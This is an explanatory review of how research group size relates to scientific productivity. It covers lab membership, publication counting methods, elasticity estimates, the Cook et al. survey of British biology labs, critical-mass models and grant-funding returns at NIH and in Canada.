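# Research group size and productivity in academic and industrial science

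## Research groups, teams and measures of output

Most scientific research comes from research groups. A research group, or laboratory, consists of a senior scientist, called the principal investigator (PI), and the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students, technicians and other staff who work under that scientist. The PI raises the group's money and is responsible for its work. Some PIs work alone and others direct thirty people or more. Since at least the 1970s, economists, sociologists and specialists in bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications) have studied how a group's size relates to its productivity. The question matters to funders, who can spend the same budget on many small groups or a few large ones, and to PIs, because each new member needs funding and attention. It also comes up in AI alignment research, a young field that tries to make AI systems act as people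 intend, where training programmes place several junior researchers under one experienced lead.

Researchers have not settled how group size affects productivity. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 60 studies and found that large units did better in some, small units did better in others, and size made no difference in still others. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between fields and countries, but some arises because researchers have used "size" and "productivity" to mean quite different things.

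### Who works in a laboratory

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked PIs in British biology departments to list the people in their groups. Across the 398 PIs in the final sample, the average group had 7.3 people including the PI: 3.0 doctoral students, 2.1 postdocs, half a technician and 0.7 others, mostly research associates. (Someone who worked part-time, or for two PIs, counted as a fraction.)

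The PI sets the group's direction and secures its funding. Unlike the head of an industrial laboratory, a university PI has to raise the money for members' pay, and *Suggestions on leading an academic research laboratory group* compares the job to running a small business. In the Dutch biomedical laboratories described in *Accounting for Impact?*, the PI works mostly from an office, winning grants, hiring staff and identifying promising topics, while junior colleagues and technicians do the experiments.

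A postdoc has a doctorate and holds a temporary post. In a definition agreed with the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, the National Science Foundation (2007) describes the post as a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training". Postdocs are therefore officially trainees, but they can often run a project and teach students. Their work varies a good deal, and the National Science Board's *Postdoctoral Researchers* (2018) cautions that job titles are an unreliable guide to what they do. A doctoral student learns research by doing it, needs more teaching than anyone else in the group, and leaves soon after becoming good at research.

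Technicians build apparatus, write software, manage data, maintain equipment and keep laboratories safe (Royal Society, 2025). They are easy to miss in publication data, so estimates of a laboratory's size based on the names on its papers tend to be too low. Research Professional News' *Lack of recognition is “exacerbated by a lack of understanding of technical roles”* reports that 63% of 1,766 British technicians surveyed said technical staff do not get appropriate credit for their contributions to research.

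### Four meanings of size

"Size" can mean the number of people in a PI's group, authors on a paper, people on a company's project team, or academics in a department. The PI's group is the natural unit for studying how many people one scientist should direct. It is also the hardest to observe, because no public database records who belongs to which laboratory, so researchers have to ask for this information.

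Author lists are much easier to obtain. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2014), in *Team size matters*, sorted 32.5 million papers by number of authors and found that papers with more authors attract more citations. In the natural and medical sciences, the rise continues up to about 45 authors. But the number of authors on a paper doesn't show the size of a laboratory. The papers that Cook and colleagues collected had 9.3 authors on average, more than the average group had members, so many of those authors must have belonged to other groups. A laboratory of thirty can also produce a two-author paper. The citation finding is about individual papers and doesn't show how many papers the same people would have written in smaller teams, or who was supervising whom. Group size and number of authors still get confused. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*,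 for example, reports on "research group size" but appears to mean the number of authors.

In a company, managers assign people to projects and can move them when a project ends. The goal is usually a product or process, and the results may never appear in a journal. Members of a project team share one task, whereas doctoral students in a university laboratory often have their own projects. A finding that meetings slow down once a team exceeds ten people may therefore have little relevance to a PI whose ten students work on separate problems. The review by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues excluded studies that covered only private-sector research.

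Some papers call university departments "groups", which can seriously mislead readers about group size. In 2021 the UK's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, covered 76,132 academic staff in 1,876 submissions, each roughly a department (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022, *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*). That is about 41 academics per submission, many with a group of their own. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*, analysed scores from an earlier round of this assessment and argued that "groups" have an upper critical mass, beyond which additional people add less to quality. In related work they put it at about 41 people in medical science, 21 in biology and 11 in economics and statistics. These figures count academics but not their students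 and technicians, so the biology figure does not show that one biologist can supervise 21 people.

A department of forty PIs can double its head count by hiring forty more PIs or by giving every existing PI twice as many students, but only the second option reduces the supervision available to each student. Large institutions can also share an expensive scanner or a legal office, but this doesn't increase the attention a PI can give each student. The review by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues is consistent with this difference between institutions and teams. Among studies of whole universities or institutes that reached a single conclusion, nine of 13 found that larger ones were more productive for their size and three found the opposite. Among studies of research teams, three found larger teams more productive, three found smaller teams more productive, three found no difference and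 two found that an intermediate size was best.

### Measures of output

Publications are the usual yardstick. Of the 51 studies of scale in the same review, 26 counted publications and only a couple counted patents.

The simplest method is full counting, in which each author, or each group with an author on the paper, gets credit for one whole paper. A paper written by three groups is therefore counted three times. Under fractional counting, each of *n* authors gets 1/*n*. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a paper with five authors, each of whom gets 1 under full counting and 0.2 under fractional counting. An institution's fractional share is the sum of its authors' shares, so a university with two of the five authors gets 0.4, as in the example in the CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Indicators*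 (2025), a guide to a ranking of universities by publications. Likewise, a laboratory with three authors on a ten-author paper has produced one paper by full counting and 0.3 by fractional counting. If large groups collaborate more with outsiders, full counting overstates their output.

Counting each paper in full or dividing it among its coauthors can lead to different conclusions about productivity. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, followed 41,427 scientists through the first fifteen years of their publishing careers. The total number of papers per scientist has risen in recent decades, but the increase disappeared when they divided that total by the average number of coauthors. This method is rougher than crediting a scientist with 1/*n* of each paper that has *n* authors.

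Dividing credit equally among authors ignores differences in their contributions, and some contribute nothing. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (Marcelino, 2026) cites pooled surveys from the health sciences in which 18% of respondents perceived honorary authorship, meaning credit without a substantial contribution. Applying the formal criteria of medical journal editors raised the figure to 51%. Between 28 and 34% of students reported having to include a senior colleague who had not earned authorship. This matters for research on group size because, if the PI is named on every paper from the laboratory, the PI's paper count rises with every new member, whatever the PI did.

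In biology the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last author is the PI who led it. Counting only papers on which the PI comes first or last therefore gives a closer estimate of the group's own output. The PIs in Cook and colleagues' sample averaged 22.0 papers over five years, but only 11.6 as first or last author. The method fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. It can also make comparisons over time misleading, because a paper normally has one first author however many authors it lists. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* reports that the number of authors per article at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. Later trainees published as many papers as earlier ones, about 3.6 each, but fewer as first author.

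Citation counts are meant to measure how much a paper mattered. Thelwall and colleagues compared them with the provisional scores that expert assessors gave 87,739 articles in the 2021 exercise. Citations, adjusted for field and year, correlated with those scores in every field, but only at between 0.1 and 0.5, and no field had a citation count above which every article was excellent. Scientists also cite papers for background, to refute them, or because they know the author. Team size can raise citation counts directly, since twenty authors who each cite their joint paper once give it twenty citations. When Larivière and colleagues removed such self-citations, papers with long author lists were still cited more, but it is hard to say whether this reflects better work or a wider circle of acquaintances.

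A journal's impact factor is a citation average. The 2025 figure is the number of citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026). A journal with 200 articles and 600 citations scores 3.0. Researchers often use the figure to grade individual papers, but a few heavily cited papers pull the average up. In most journals, only around 30% of papers reach the journal's impact factor, according to *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018). The two-year window also captures only about 15% of the citations that a biomedical paper collects over thirty years. Averages differ by field as well, at 3.5 for journals in biomedical research and 1.0 for those in mathematics.

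*Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2017) defends the impact factor. It argues that citations are a noisy sign of an article's value, but that if the noise cancels out across a journal, the average can be quite accurate even when single counts are not. The argument is fair, and it applies with some force to a group with fifty papers. But averaging does not correct for differences between fields, or for people changing their behaviour to raise the number. One PI in the Dutch study made incoming doctoral students agree to a minimum of "impact points" before they could submit a thesis.

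Bibliometricians have since added other measures, such as the disruption index (whether later papers cite a work instead of its sources) and the L-ratio (the share of a paper's authors who played a leading role). However, most of the evidence on laboratories is based on papers and citations.

### Average output, marginal output and elasticity

Suppose that a PI working alone writes four papers a year, and that each person who joins the group adds two.

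| People in the group, with the PI | Papers a year | Average output | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | |
| 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 8 | 18 | 2.25 | 2 |

Average output is the group's output divided by its number of members. Marginal output is the extra output from adding one more member. In this invented group, the average falls from 4 to 2.25 and would approach 2 if the group kept growing, even though the last recruit adds as much as the first. The average drops whenever a newcomer adds less than the current average, even if that newcomer adds at least as much as the previous one did.

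A PI who is thinking of hiring should look at marginal output. A funder has a further comparison to make, because eight people in one group write 18 papers, while the same eight in two groups of four, each with its own PI, write 20. (This presumes that a second PI of the same quality exists, and PIs cost more than students.)

The literature uses "diminishing returns" inconsistently, to mean a fall in either average productivity or the gain from each new member. *Absolute and specific measures of research group excellence* (2012) describes the Ringelmann effect, which takes its name from old experiments on people pulling a rope, as a fall in average productivity. Kenna and Berche describe it as a shrinking gain from each new member. Returns do not have to diminish at all. In *Size, Age and Productivity*, Cohen (1991) sketches the possible shapes: output can grow faster than size, more slowly,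 in proportion, or first faster and then more slowly. An ideal middle size exists only in the last case.

Many studies sum up the relation in one number, the elasticity. It is the exponent *b* in

output = *a* × size^*b*

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log(output) = log(*a*) + *b* log(size), whose slope is easy to estimate. Doubling a group's size doubles its output if *b* is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if *b* is 0.5. In the invented group, going from one person to two multiplies output by 1.5, an elasticity of 0.58, while going from four to eight multiplies it by 1.8, an elasticity of 0.85. A single elasticity for a whole sample therefore combines different values and depends on how many small groups the sample contains.

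There is a less obvious trap here. A curve of this form with *b* between 0 and 1 bends at every point, so anyone who fits it has put falling marginal output into the answer in advance. Cook and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.57, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. Then they fitted a straight line to the same data and got roughly 10.1 papers over five years plus 1.9 for each member besides the PI. Two kinds of curve did not fit significantly better. Average output fell in their sample, then, while marginal output seems to have stayed about constant. The management researcher Christopher Liu got a different result. In a laboratory of about ten people one more member went with an extra quarter of a publication, and the gain shrank as laboratories grew, according to a university newsletter, Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?*

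*Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) defines size as the number of a scientist's coauthors. Its elasticities range from 0.51 to 0.68, close to Cook and colleagues' 0.57, but this similarity is not evidence that the two studies measured the same thing.

### Why average output might fall

Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found that the quantitative studies in their review did not weigh the possible causes against each other. At least four causes are possible, and they require different remedies.

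In the table above, output per person falls as the group grows because the contribution of the PI, the most productive member, is averaged over more people. Cook and colleagues favour this dilution explanation for British biology because they found that output rose in a straight line with group size, though they add that they cannot tell whether PIs contribute as much in larger groups. If dilution accounts for the whole fall, hiring does not reduce the PI's own output.

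Groups do lose productivity to coordination. Four people form six pairs and eight people form 28, so the work of keeping everyone informed can grow much faster than the group. Kenna and Berche think that research quality levels off when a group outgrows the number of people with whom one person can meaningfully communicate. They contrast this with the view of most psychologists, who attribute the Ringelmann effect to lost motivation. The shape of a curve is weak evidence for either explanation, and the groups in their curve are close to departments.

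Thin supervision is easy to confuse with dilution, since both involve one PI and many members, but only thin supervision makes the members do worse. A PI with ten hours a week for mentoring can give five people two hours each but ten people only one. Working scientists find this plausible. A contributor to *Question of the month* on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, had heard that six or seven members is ideal because the PI "has time to follow everyone", and that ten is the limit. In the interview *First person*, the biologist Eleanor McKay describes students who lose months on a routine technique because nobody is available to train them, and recommends more permanent staff scientists. These are opinions, but they suggest a test. If supervision is the bottleneck, adding an experienced person who can teach should help more than adding another student.

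Weaker recruits would also lower a larger group's average output, even if the group were well organised. A PI who can choose the best two applicants may have to accept weaker ones to fill six places. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) looked for such differences among Italian academics and found that the quality of researchers varied with group size in 59 of 183 fields. In those fields, any link between size and average productivity might reflect who was in the group rather than how large it was. The bias can also run the other way, because successful PIs attract both money and strong applicants (a case of endogeneity, where the causes of output also affect group size). To distinguish weak recruits from thin supervision, a researcher would have to follow the same people as their group grew. If their output holds steady and only the newcomers publish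 less, recruitment is the more likely cause.

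## Head counts of laboratories set against their publications

The most direct way to study group size is to count each laboratory's members and papers. Few researchers have done this, and their results differ.

### A survey of British biology laboratories

In October 2012 and October 2013, Cook and colleagues emailed the PIs in British biology departments that had taken part in the 2008 national research assessment. They asked each PI how many people were in the group that day, then looked up the PI's papers from the previous five years. Of the 2,849 PIs they contacted, 398 replied and had stayed at one university long enough to be included. That is 14%, although the paper prints it as 10%. In the referees' reports, published as PeerJ's *Review History* (2015), David Currie complained that this percentage does not separate PIs who ignored the email from PIs who had recently moved. Cook and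 colleagues suspect that small or unproductive groups were less likely to answer. Leaving out recent movers probably also excluded many young PIs.

The groups ranged from a lone principal investigator (PI) to 31 people. The estimated elasticity was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many papers, but size explained less than 20% of the variation in paper counts. Individual PIs had from 0 to 177 papers, and paper counts differed enormously among groups of the same size.

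Group size was even more weakly linked to impact factor and citations, explaining only about 2% of the variation in each. Doubling a group went with a rise of about 7% in the average impact factor of its papers and about 9% in their yearly citations, which correspond to exponents of 0.10 and 0.12. Both measures are averages per paper, so if doubling a group simply produced twice as much of the same work, the exponents would be 0. Larger groups therefore did very slightly better per paper, although Cook and colleagues confusingly also call this diminishing returns because the exponents are below 1. Adding the exponents for papers and for citations per paper gives roughly 0.69 for a group's total citations. Citations per member therefore also fall as groups grow, but less steeply than papers per member.

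### Dilution of the PI

The straight line that Cook and colleagues fitted was:

papers over five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members besides the PI

| Members besides the PI | Papers over five years | Average output, counting the PI | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 3.95 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.53 | 1.9 |

The larger group has four times as many members but only about twice as many papers, so its output per person is 36% lower. Its twelfth member adds as many papers as its third. Output per person falls only because the 10.1 papers that each group gets regardless of size are divided among four people in the small group and thirteen in the large one. Between these two points the straight line has an elasticity of 0.62, so it describes much the same pattern as the estimate of 0.57.

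Cook and colleagues attribute the lower output per person in larger groups to dilution of the PI's contribution rather than inefficiency, because inefficiency would have made the line of publications against group size bend downwards. However, most of the groups had fewer than ten people, so a bend at fifteen or twenty would have been hard to detect.

It is much less clear that the 10.1 papers measure what a PI contributes. The first draft stated that PIs were on average five times as productive as other members. A referee objected that PIs are usually authors on their members' papers, while members need not be authors on the PI's, and the claim does not appear in the published abstract. Currie raised the deeper objection that the data include PIs with and without students, but no students without PIs. The 1.9 papers are therefore what a member adds minus any papers the PI gives up to supervise.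 If each student wrote three papers and took up time in which the PI would have written one, the line would rise by two papers per student, just as it would if each student wrote two and supervision took none of the PI's time. So the survey can't show that hiring doesn't reduce the PI's own output.

The head count may also differ from the laboratory's size when the research was done. A PI with two people in the laboratory on the day of the email may have had eight three years earlier, when much of the work was under way. Random errors like this flatten a fitted line and raise its intercept, so the true figure for each member is probably higher than 1.9 and the PI's share lower than 10.1. These errors would also lower the estimated elasticity, so part of the apparent dilution may come from a poor measure of size.

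Collaboration also inflates the starting point, since a PI with no lab members can still coauthor other people's papers. Counting only papers with the PI as first or last author gave an elasticity of 0.56, reassuringly close to the earlier estimate. Cook and colleagues did not try fractional counting, an omission that matters more as author lists grow. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) compared early-career researchers and found that recent cohorts published 22 to 46% more papers than the earliest ones, depending on the field, but that their average share of each paper fell.

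The figure of 1.9 also averages over different kinds of recruits. Each postdoc was associated with 3.48 extra papers over five years, compared with 1.53 for each doctoral student and 1.98 for each of the other researchers. Technicians made no detectable difference, but the average group had only half a technician, so this was a poor test. The gap between postdocs and students was no longer statistically significant among papers with the PI as first or last author, so some of the postdocs' advantage may come from outside collaborations.

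### Whether to fund more PIs

Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers from many small groups than from a few large ones, but this depends on the relative cost of PIs and other members. If a member costs a fraction *c* of what a PI costs, the price of one PI buys 1/*c* members, who add 1.9/*c* papers, while a new PI adds 10.1. The two are equal when *c* is 0.19, which agrees with the threshold of about 20% from Cook and colleagues' logarithmic fit. For the price of one PI, members add 3.8 papers if each costs half as much as a PI, and 19 if each costs a tenth as much. Cook and colleagues did not have salary data, but they thought it unlikely that a British PI costs more than five times as much as the average postdoc or student.

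The calculation assumes that a new PI would bring the full 10.1 papers. Cook and colleagues concede that appointing more PIs would probably lower their average quality, and if a new PI brought only five papers, the threshold would double to 38% of a PI's cost. Correcting the errors in the head counts would also raise the threshold. If a line through the same averages started at 6 papers, it would have to rise by about 2.5 per member, and members would then be the better buy at anything below 42% of a PI's cost. The advice may well still be right for British biology, but the margin is thinner than a threshold of 20% suggests. Paper counts also exclude the teaching that PIs do, and some research needs a large group.

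### Earlier surveys

The dilution explanation does not fit the best-known earlier study, Cohen's *Publication Rate as a Function of Laboratory Size* (1981). Cohen took staff numbers and publications from the annual reports of three biomedical institutions: Rockefeller University in New York, the National Cancer Institute in Bethesda and the National Institute for Medical Research in London. Across 127 laboratories with between 1 and 46 scientists, each additional scientist was associated with about 1.1 more publications a year. Output was proportional to size, so output per scientist did not fall in larger laboratories. Size explained 68% of the variation in output, far more than in the British survey.

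Cook and colleagues suggest that Cohen found no sign of dilution because he had too few laboratories in each institution to detect a starting point above zero. That is possible, especially in London, where there were only 21. But the laboratories were also of a different kind. One at the National Cancer Institute had 19 scientists, 14 of them senior. When a laboratory adds senior scientists as well as junior ones, its growth doesn't spread a single leader's contribution more thinly. Cohen also counted publications by anyone in the laboratory, including those its head had not co-written. His result therefore doesn't show that one supervisor could direct 46 trainees.

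Ten years later, Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, reanalyzed other researchers' data and again found output proportional to size. He criticized M. M. Qurashi's argument, based on records from Pakistani government laboratories, that research sections should have no more than 30 scientists. The early records each covered two years and the later ones a single year, and Qurashi had apparently not adjusted for this. Because the laboratories were smaller in the early years, small laboratories looked about twice as productive as they were. After converting the counts to annual figures, Cohen found about 1.26 papers a year per senior scientist at every size.

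In *Publication rate as a function of the laboratory/group size*, Qurashi (1984) reanalysed Cohen's figures from Bethesda and London. He sorted the laboratories into bands three people wide and found peaks in output per person at 6, 16 and 27 people. It is hard to see why laboratories would have three ideal sizes with worse ones in between. With only 67 laboratories spread over about fifteen bands, one prolific laboratory could easily create a peak.

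The way researchers define a group can also create an apparent effect of size. J. T. Wallmark and colleagues reported in 1973 that efficiency rose exponentially with team size in research on the Gunn effect, a phenomenon in semiconductors. They counted everyone at an institution who had published on the subject as one team, which gave IBM a team of 125 and left out anyone who had worked on the subject without publishing. Cohen reanalysed their 18 published data points and found no significant relation. Staff lists are safer because they include people who publish nothing.

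The largest of the early surveys came from a UNESCO study of research groups in six countries, published in 1979. For the Swedish part, Rikard Stankiewicz studied 172 randomly selected academic groups in science and technology. He averaged each group's size over three years, which should match its papers better than a single day's head count. Size and the age of the group together explained only 4% of the variation in output per scientist, so a group had little to gain from reaching an optimal size, even if one existed. Cohen therefore reads Stankiewicz as finding almost no effect. Cook and colleagues cite him for an optimal group size, but add that such claims have limited statistical support.

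Later surveys have reached conflicting results. Cook and colleagues list studies from Germany, France and Mexico in which output grew less than proportionally with group size, and they see a similar pattern in American grant records. But *Are there scale economies in scientific production*, based on a survey of German groups in three fields, reports increasing returns over some size ranges and at least constant returns over the rest. Its method estimates the most that groups can produce with given resources, whereas Cook and colleagues estimated what a typical group produces. The best large groups could be very efficient even if the typical one is not.

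### The critical-mass model

Some funders believe that researchers do better work once their group reaches a "critical mass". Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it on scores from Britain's 2008 research assessment. Their "groups" are whole departmental submissions, not laboratories.

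Assessors graded each submission's research, and Kenna and Berche combined the grades with the weights that the English funding council used. If *p*₄ is the percentage of world-leading work, *p*₃ the percentage of internationally excellent work and *p*₂ the percentage of internationally recognised work, then

quality = *p*₄ + (3/7)*p*₃ + (1/7)*p*₂

A submission scores 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 if 20% of its work is in the top grade and 35% is in each of the next two grades. Kenna and Berche treat this score as research strength per head and multiply it by the number of researchers, *N*, to get total strength.

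The model starts with researchers who work independently. If each contributes *a*, total strength is *aN*, and quality per head is *a* in a department of any size. Next, colleagues help each other. *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and if each pair adds *b*, then

total strength = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2

quality per head = *a* + *b*(*N* − 1)/2

In the model, quality per head at first rises linearly with department size, because each newcomer gives everyone else one more colleague to work with. Nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of people, so the model assumes that a department splits into subgroups above some size, *N*c. Each researcher then has about as many close colleagues as before, plus some weaker contact with other subgroups, so quality per head rises slowly or stops rising.

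Kenna and Berche estimated *N*c by fitting two straight lines and finding the point where they meet. This point was about 25 researchers, give or take 5, for physics and about 13, give or take 2, for applied mathematics. They define critical mass as half of *N*c, or about 13 in physics and 6 in applied mathematics.

The factor of one half comes from asking where one extra researcher would add most to total strength. In the simple case where quality per head is flat above the break, a newcomer to a large department adds that department's quality per head, *a* + *b*(*N*c − 1)/2. A newcomer to a smaller department adds their own work plus a link to each existing colleague, or *a* + *bN*. The smaller department gains more once *N* exceeds (*N*c − 1)/2, which is roughly half the break point. (Kenna and Berche get exactly half by treating *N* as continuous.) Below that size, the newcomer adds more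 to the large department. Critical mass in this sense is a rule for placing staff, and Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) stress in *Academic research groups* that quality does not jump when a department reaches it.

The British scores tend to rise with size and then level off, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism. Fitting two straight lines will produce a break in almost any curve that flattens gradually, whatever the cause. In computer science, breaks at 11, 33 and 49 fitted nearly equally well. Kenna and Berche took this as a sign of three kinds of computer science, but it could also mean that the break cannot be located from the data. In chemistry they could not show that the slope changed at all, and they left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern. The scores were also based partly on things that large departments tend to have. According to *Normalization of peer-evaluation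 measures of group research quality across academic disciplines*, a fifth of the biology score was for research environment, which included research income and infrastructure.

The model also describes colleagues who exchange ideas with one another and does not include a supervisor. Berche and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses groups built around a single senior professor, as in German universities, and these groups most resemble a laboratory.

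### Italian universities, field by field

In *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2012), Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo published quantitative evidence that did not support Berche and colleagues' theory. Berche and colleagues still wrote in 2015 that all the quantitative evidence supported it. Abramo and colleagues studied 39,508 scientists at 77 Italian universities from 2004 to 2008, grouping them by university and narrow field, such as organic chemistry. They adjusted each paper's citations for its subject and year, divided the credit among its authors and then calculated each group's total per head.

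In each of 183 fields, they split universities into small and large, and into more and less productive, and tested whether the two divisions were related. They set aside the 59 fields where researcher quality varied with unit size. Of the remaining 124 fields, 106 showed no significant link between size and productivity, and larger units did better in the other 18. None of the eight physics fields showed a link, although Kenna and Berche found a clear break in physics.

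Abramo and colleagues accepted results at the 10% level, so chance alone should have produced about 12 positive results across the 124 fields, compared with the 18 they found. About half of those chance results should have favoured small units, but all 18 favoured large ones, so there may be a real effect in a few fields. In organic chemistry, 15 of 24 large units were in the more productive half, against 9 of 24 small ones, and this difference was only just significant, so the test would have missed smaller effects in many fields.

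Even so, the Italian results make it hard to believe that every discipline has a critical mass. Italian universities at the time were unusually similar, with salaries and teaching hours fixed by law and little competition for staff. In Britain, strong departments can attract strong researchers and grow, and that alone could make large departments score higher. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but think it is secondary, because it would not explain why scores level off. A department might also benefit from having many specialities even if no single speciality benefits from being large. Both the British scores and the Italian data are based on counts of academics and give little information about how many trainees each academic supervises.

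### The tally across 60 studies

Six of the studies of scale reviewed by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues covered individual PIs, and 13 covered research teams, by which the reviewers mean laboratories or units within a department.

| Finding | Studies of PIs | Studies of research teams |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows less than in proportion to size | 2 | 3 |
| Output grows more than in proportion | 1 | 3 |
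| Output grows in proportion | 1 | 3 |
| An intermediate size is best | 0 | 2 |
| Different results in different circumstances | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 13 |

This is close to an even split, but the tally counts a survey of 20 laboratories the same as a survey of 400. The reviewers tried to grade the studies by quality but gave up because the methods were too different. Some of the labels are also debatable. The review describes Kenna and Berche as finding that quality falls above a certain size, but their fitted lines mostly level off or keep rising slowly. Hildrun Kretschmer's study of 56 molecular biology groups did report a turning point at the scale of a laboratory, finding that productivity might start to decline above 6 to 12 members.

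The review's search ended in 2014, so it does not include the study by Cook and colleagues. Adding that study would make it three of seven PI studies in which output grew less than in proportion to size. Newer studies can use much larger data sets and still not belong in this count. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers 1.5 million publications responding to crises and reports that impact rose with team size at a diminishing rate that varied between crises. But it measures team size by the number of listed authors and does not count the people in their laboratories.

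## Grant and staff records: what one more award or member adds

A survey like Cook and colleagues' records each laboratory on a single day. Funders and universities have to account for every grant and everyone on the payroll, so they keep records year after year, which researchers can match to publications. Grant records cover thousands of laboratories but measure size in money. Staff records list the actual people but are much harder to get.

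### Funding and output

In *Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (2010), Jeremy Berg, then director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), studied the 2,938 investigators who held at least one of the institute's main research grants in 2006. He added up each investigator's grants of this kind from across the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NIGMS, and counted the papers linked to those grants from 2007 to mid-2010. The median investigator had six papers and $220,000 a year in direct costs, which exclude university overheads. When Berg sorted the investigators into funding bands, the median number of papers rose with funding until it peaked at around $700,000 a year, as did the average impact factor of the journals.

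If the peak were real, laboratories beyond it would publish less as they got more money, but Berg did not test whether it could be due to chance. Two months later, Berg (2010), in *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants*, plotted each investigator separately and described a plateau instead, which would mean only that more money adds nothing. The correlation between funding and papers was 0.14, so a straight line explains about 2% of the variation. Berg called the analysis preliminary and noted that it left out money from outside NIH. It also compared one year of funding with more than three years of papers.

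Berg nevertheless thought the results supported the institute's policy of giving extra review to applications from well-funded laboratories. The threshold was $750,000 a year in direct costs, according to Genes to Genomes, a blog for geneticists. NIGMS used the same figure as the ceiling for a newer type of award that supports an investigator's whole research programme.

Canadian grants are far smaller. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 university researchers who won operating grants from the country's science council in 2002. These grants pay for supplies, fieldwork and students' salaries. Fortin and Currie added up each researcher's funding over four years and estimated how output rose with it, using the same kind of curve as before but with money in place of people:

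output = *a* × funding^*b*

| Field | *b* for papers | *b* for citations | *b* for citations of the best paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

A biologist with twice the funding published about 1.3 times as many papers, and a chemist about 1.8 times as many. Funding never explained more than 28% of the variation between researchers.

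Fortin and Currie conclude that impact per dollar falls as grants grow, and that funders should prefer many small grants. Their estimates support this less firmly than they suggest. None of the three exponents for citations differs significantly from 1, the value at which citations per dollar stay the same as grants grow. In animal biology, the low exponent for papers seems to come from the smallest grants. It was 0.98 for grants above roughly $25,000 a year, and in chemistry it was 1.12 above roughly $16,000, though Fortin and Currie chose these cut-offs by eye. The evidence for diminishing returns is strongest in ecology and for the number of very highly cited papers, for which the exponents ranged from 0.22 to 0.43.

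Fortin and Currie's better argument is that output varies so much that one of two average researchers will often do unusually well. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding should attract 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with average funding. But they calculated that it would get 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with average funding, whom a funder could support with the same money. This assumes that the second researcher is as good as a typical grant holder, the same assumption that made Cook and colleagues' advice to fund more PIs uncertain.

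Fortin and Currie also compared each researcher with the same person four years later. Those whose grants had grown did not publish more, on average, than before, and the best predictor of later output was earlier output. So part of the link between money and papers probably arises because committees give larger grants to people who already publish a lot. The comparison is limited because a new student may take most of four years to produce a paper, and researchers may have had other income that Fortin and Currie could not see. They also concede that student training, which they did not measure, probably does grow closely with funding.

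### Marginal returns at NIH

Michael Lauer and colleagues at NIH looked in 2017 at what each additional dollar brought, across all the investigators the agency funded. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, sets out their results and uses them to argue for limits on funding. Lauer and colleagues measured output by citations, adjusted for field and for the age of the paper, and related it to funding with a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the economist's name for the power curve above. The marginal return is the slope of that curve:

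marginal return = *a* × *b* × funding^(*b* − 1)

If *b* is a fixed number below 1, this slope falls from the first dollar. Lauer and colleagues found a slope that rose and then fell, so their *b* must have varied with the level of funding. The return on an extra dollar was highest at about $400,000 a year, and was 25 to 40% as high at half or twice that amount.

Wahls is mistaken to call $400,000 the "sweet spot" for a grant holder's funding, because the point where an extra dollar produces the most is generally not the point where the whole budget produces the most.

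| Funding a year | Output added by the last $200,000 | Total output | Output per $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| $400,000 | 6 | 8 | 4.0 |
| $600,000 | 5 | 13 | 4.3 |
| $800,000 | 2 | 15 | 3.8 |

The second $200,000 adds the most output, but a funder with a fixed budget does best by giving each investigator $600,000, where output per dollar is highest. The best level of funding on a curve like Lauer and colleagues' would therefore be somewhat above $400,000. That level is within the limits Wahls proposes, a floor of $200,000 and a ceiling of $800,000.

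The gap between the $400,000 and Berg's $700,000 is also larger than it looks, because Berg counted only direct costs, while Lauer and colleagues counted total costs, including overheads. Wahls estimates that a dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 in total, which would put Berg's peak at about $1.05 million in total costs. The two findings are still compatible, since total output can keep rising long after the return on each extra dollar has begun to fall.

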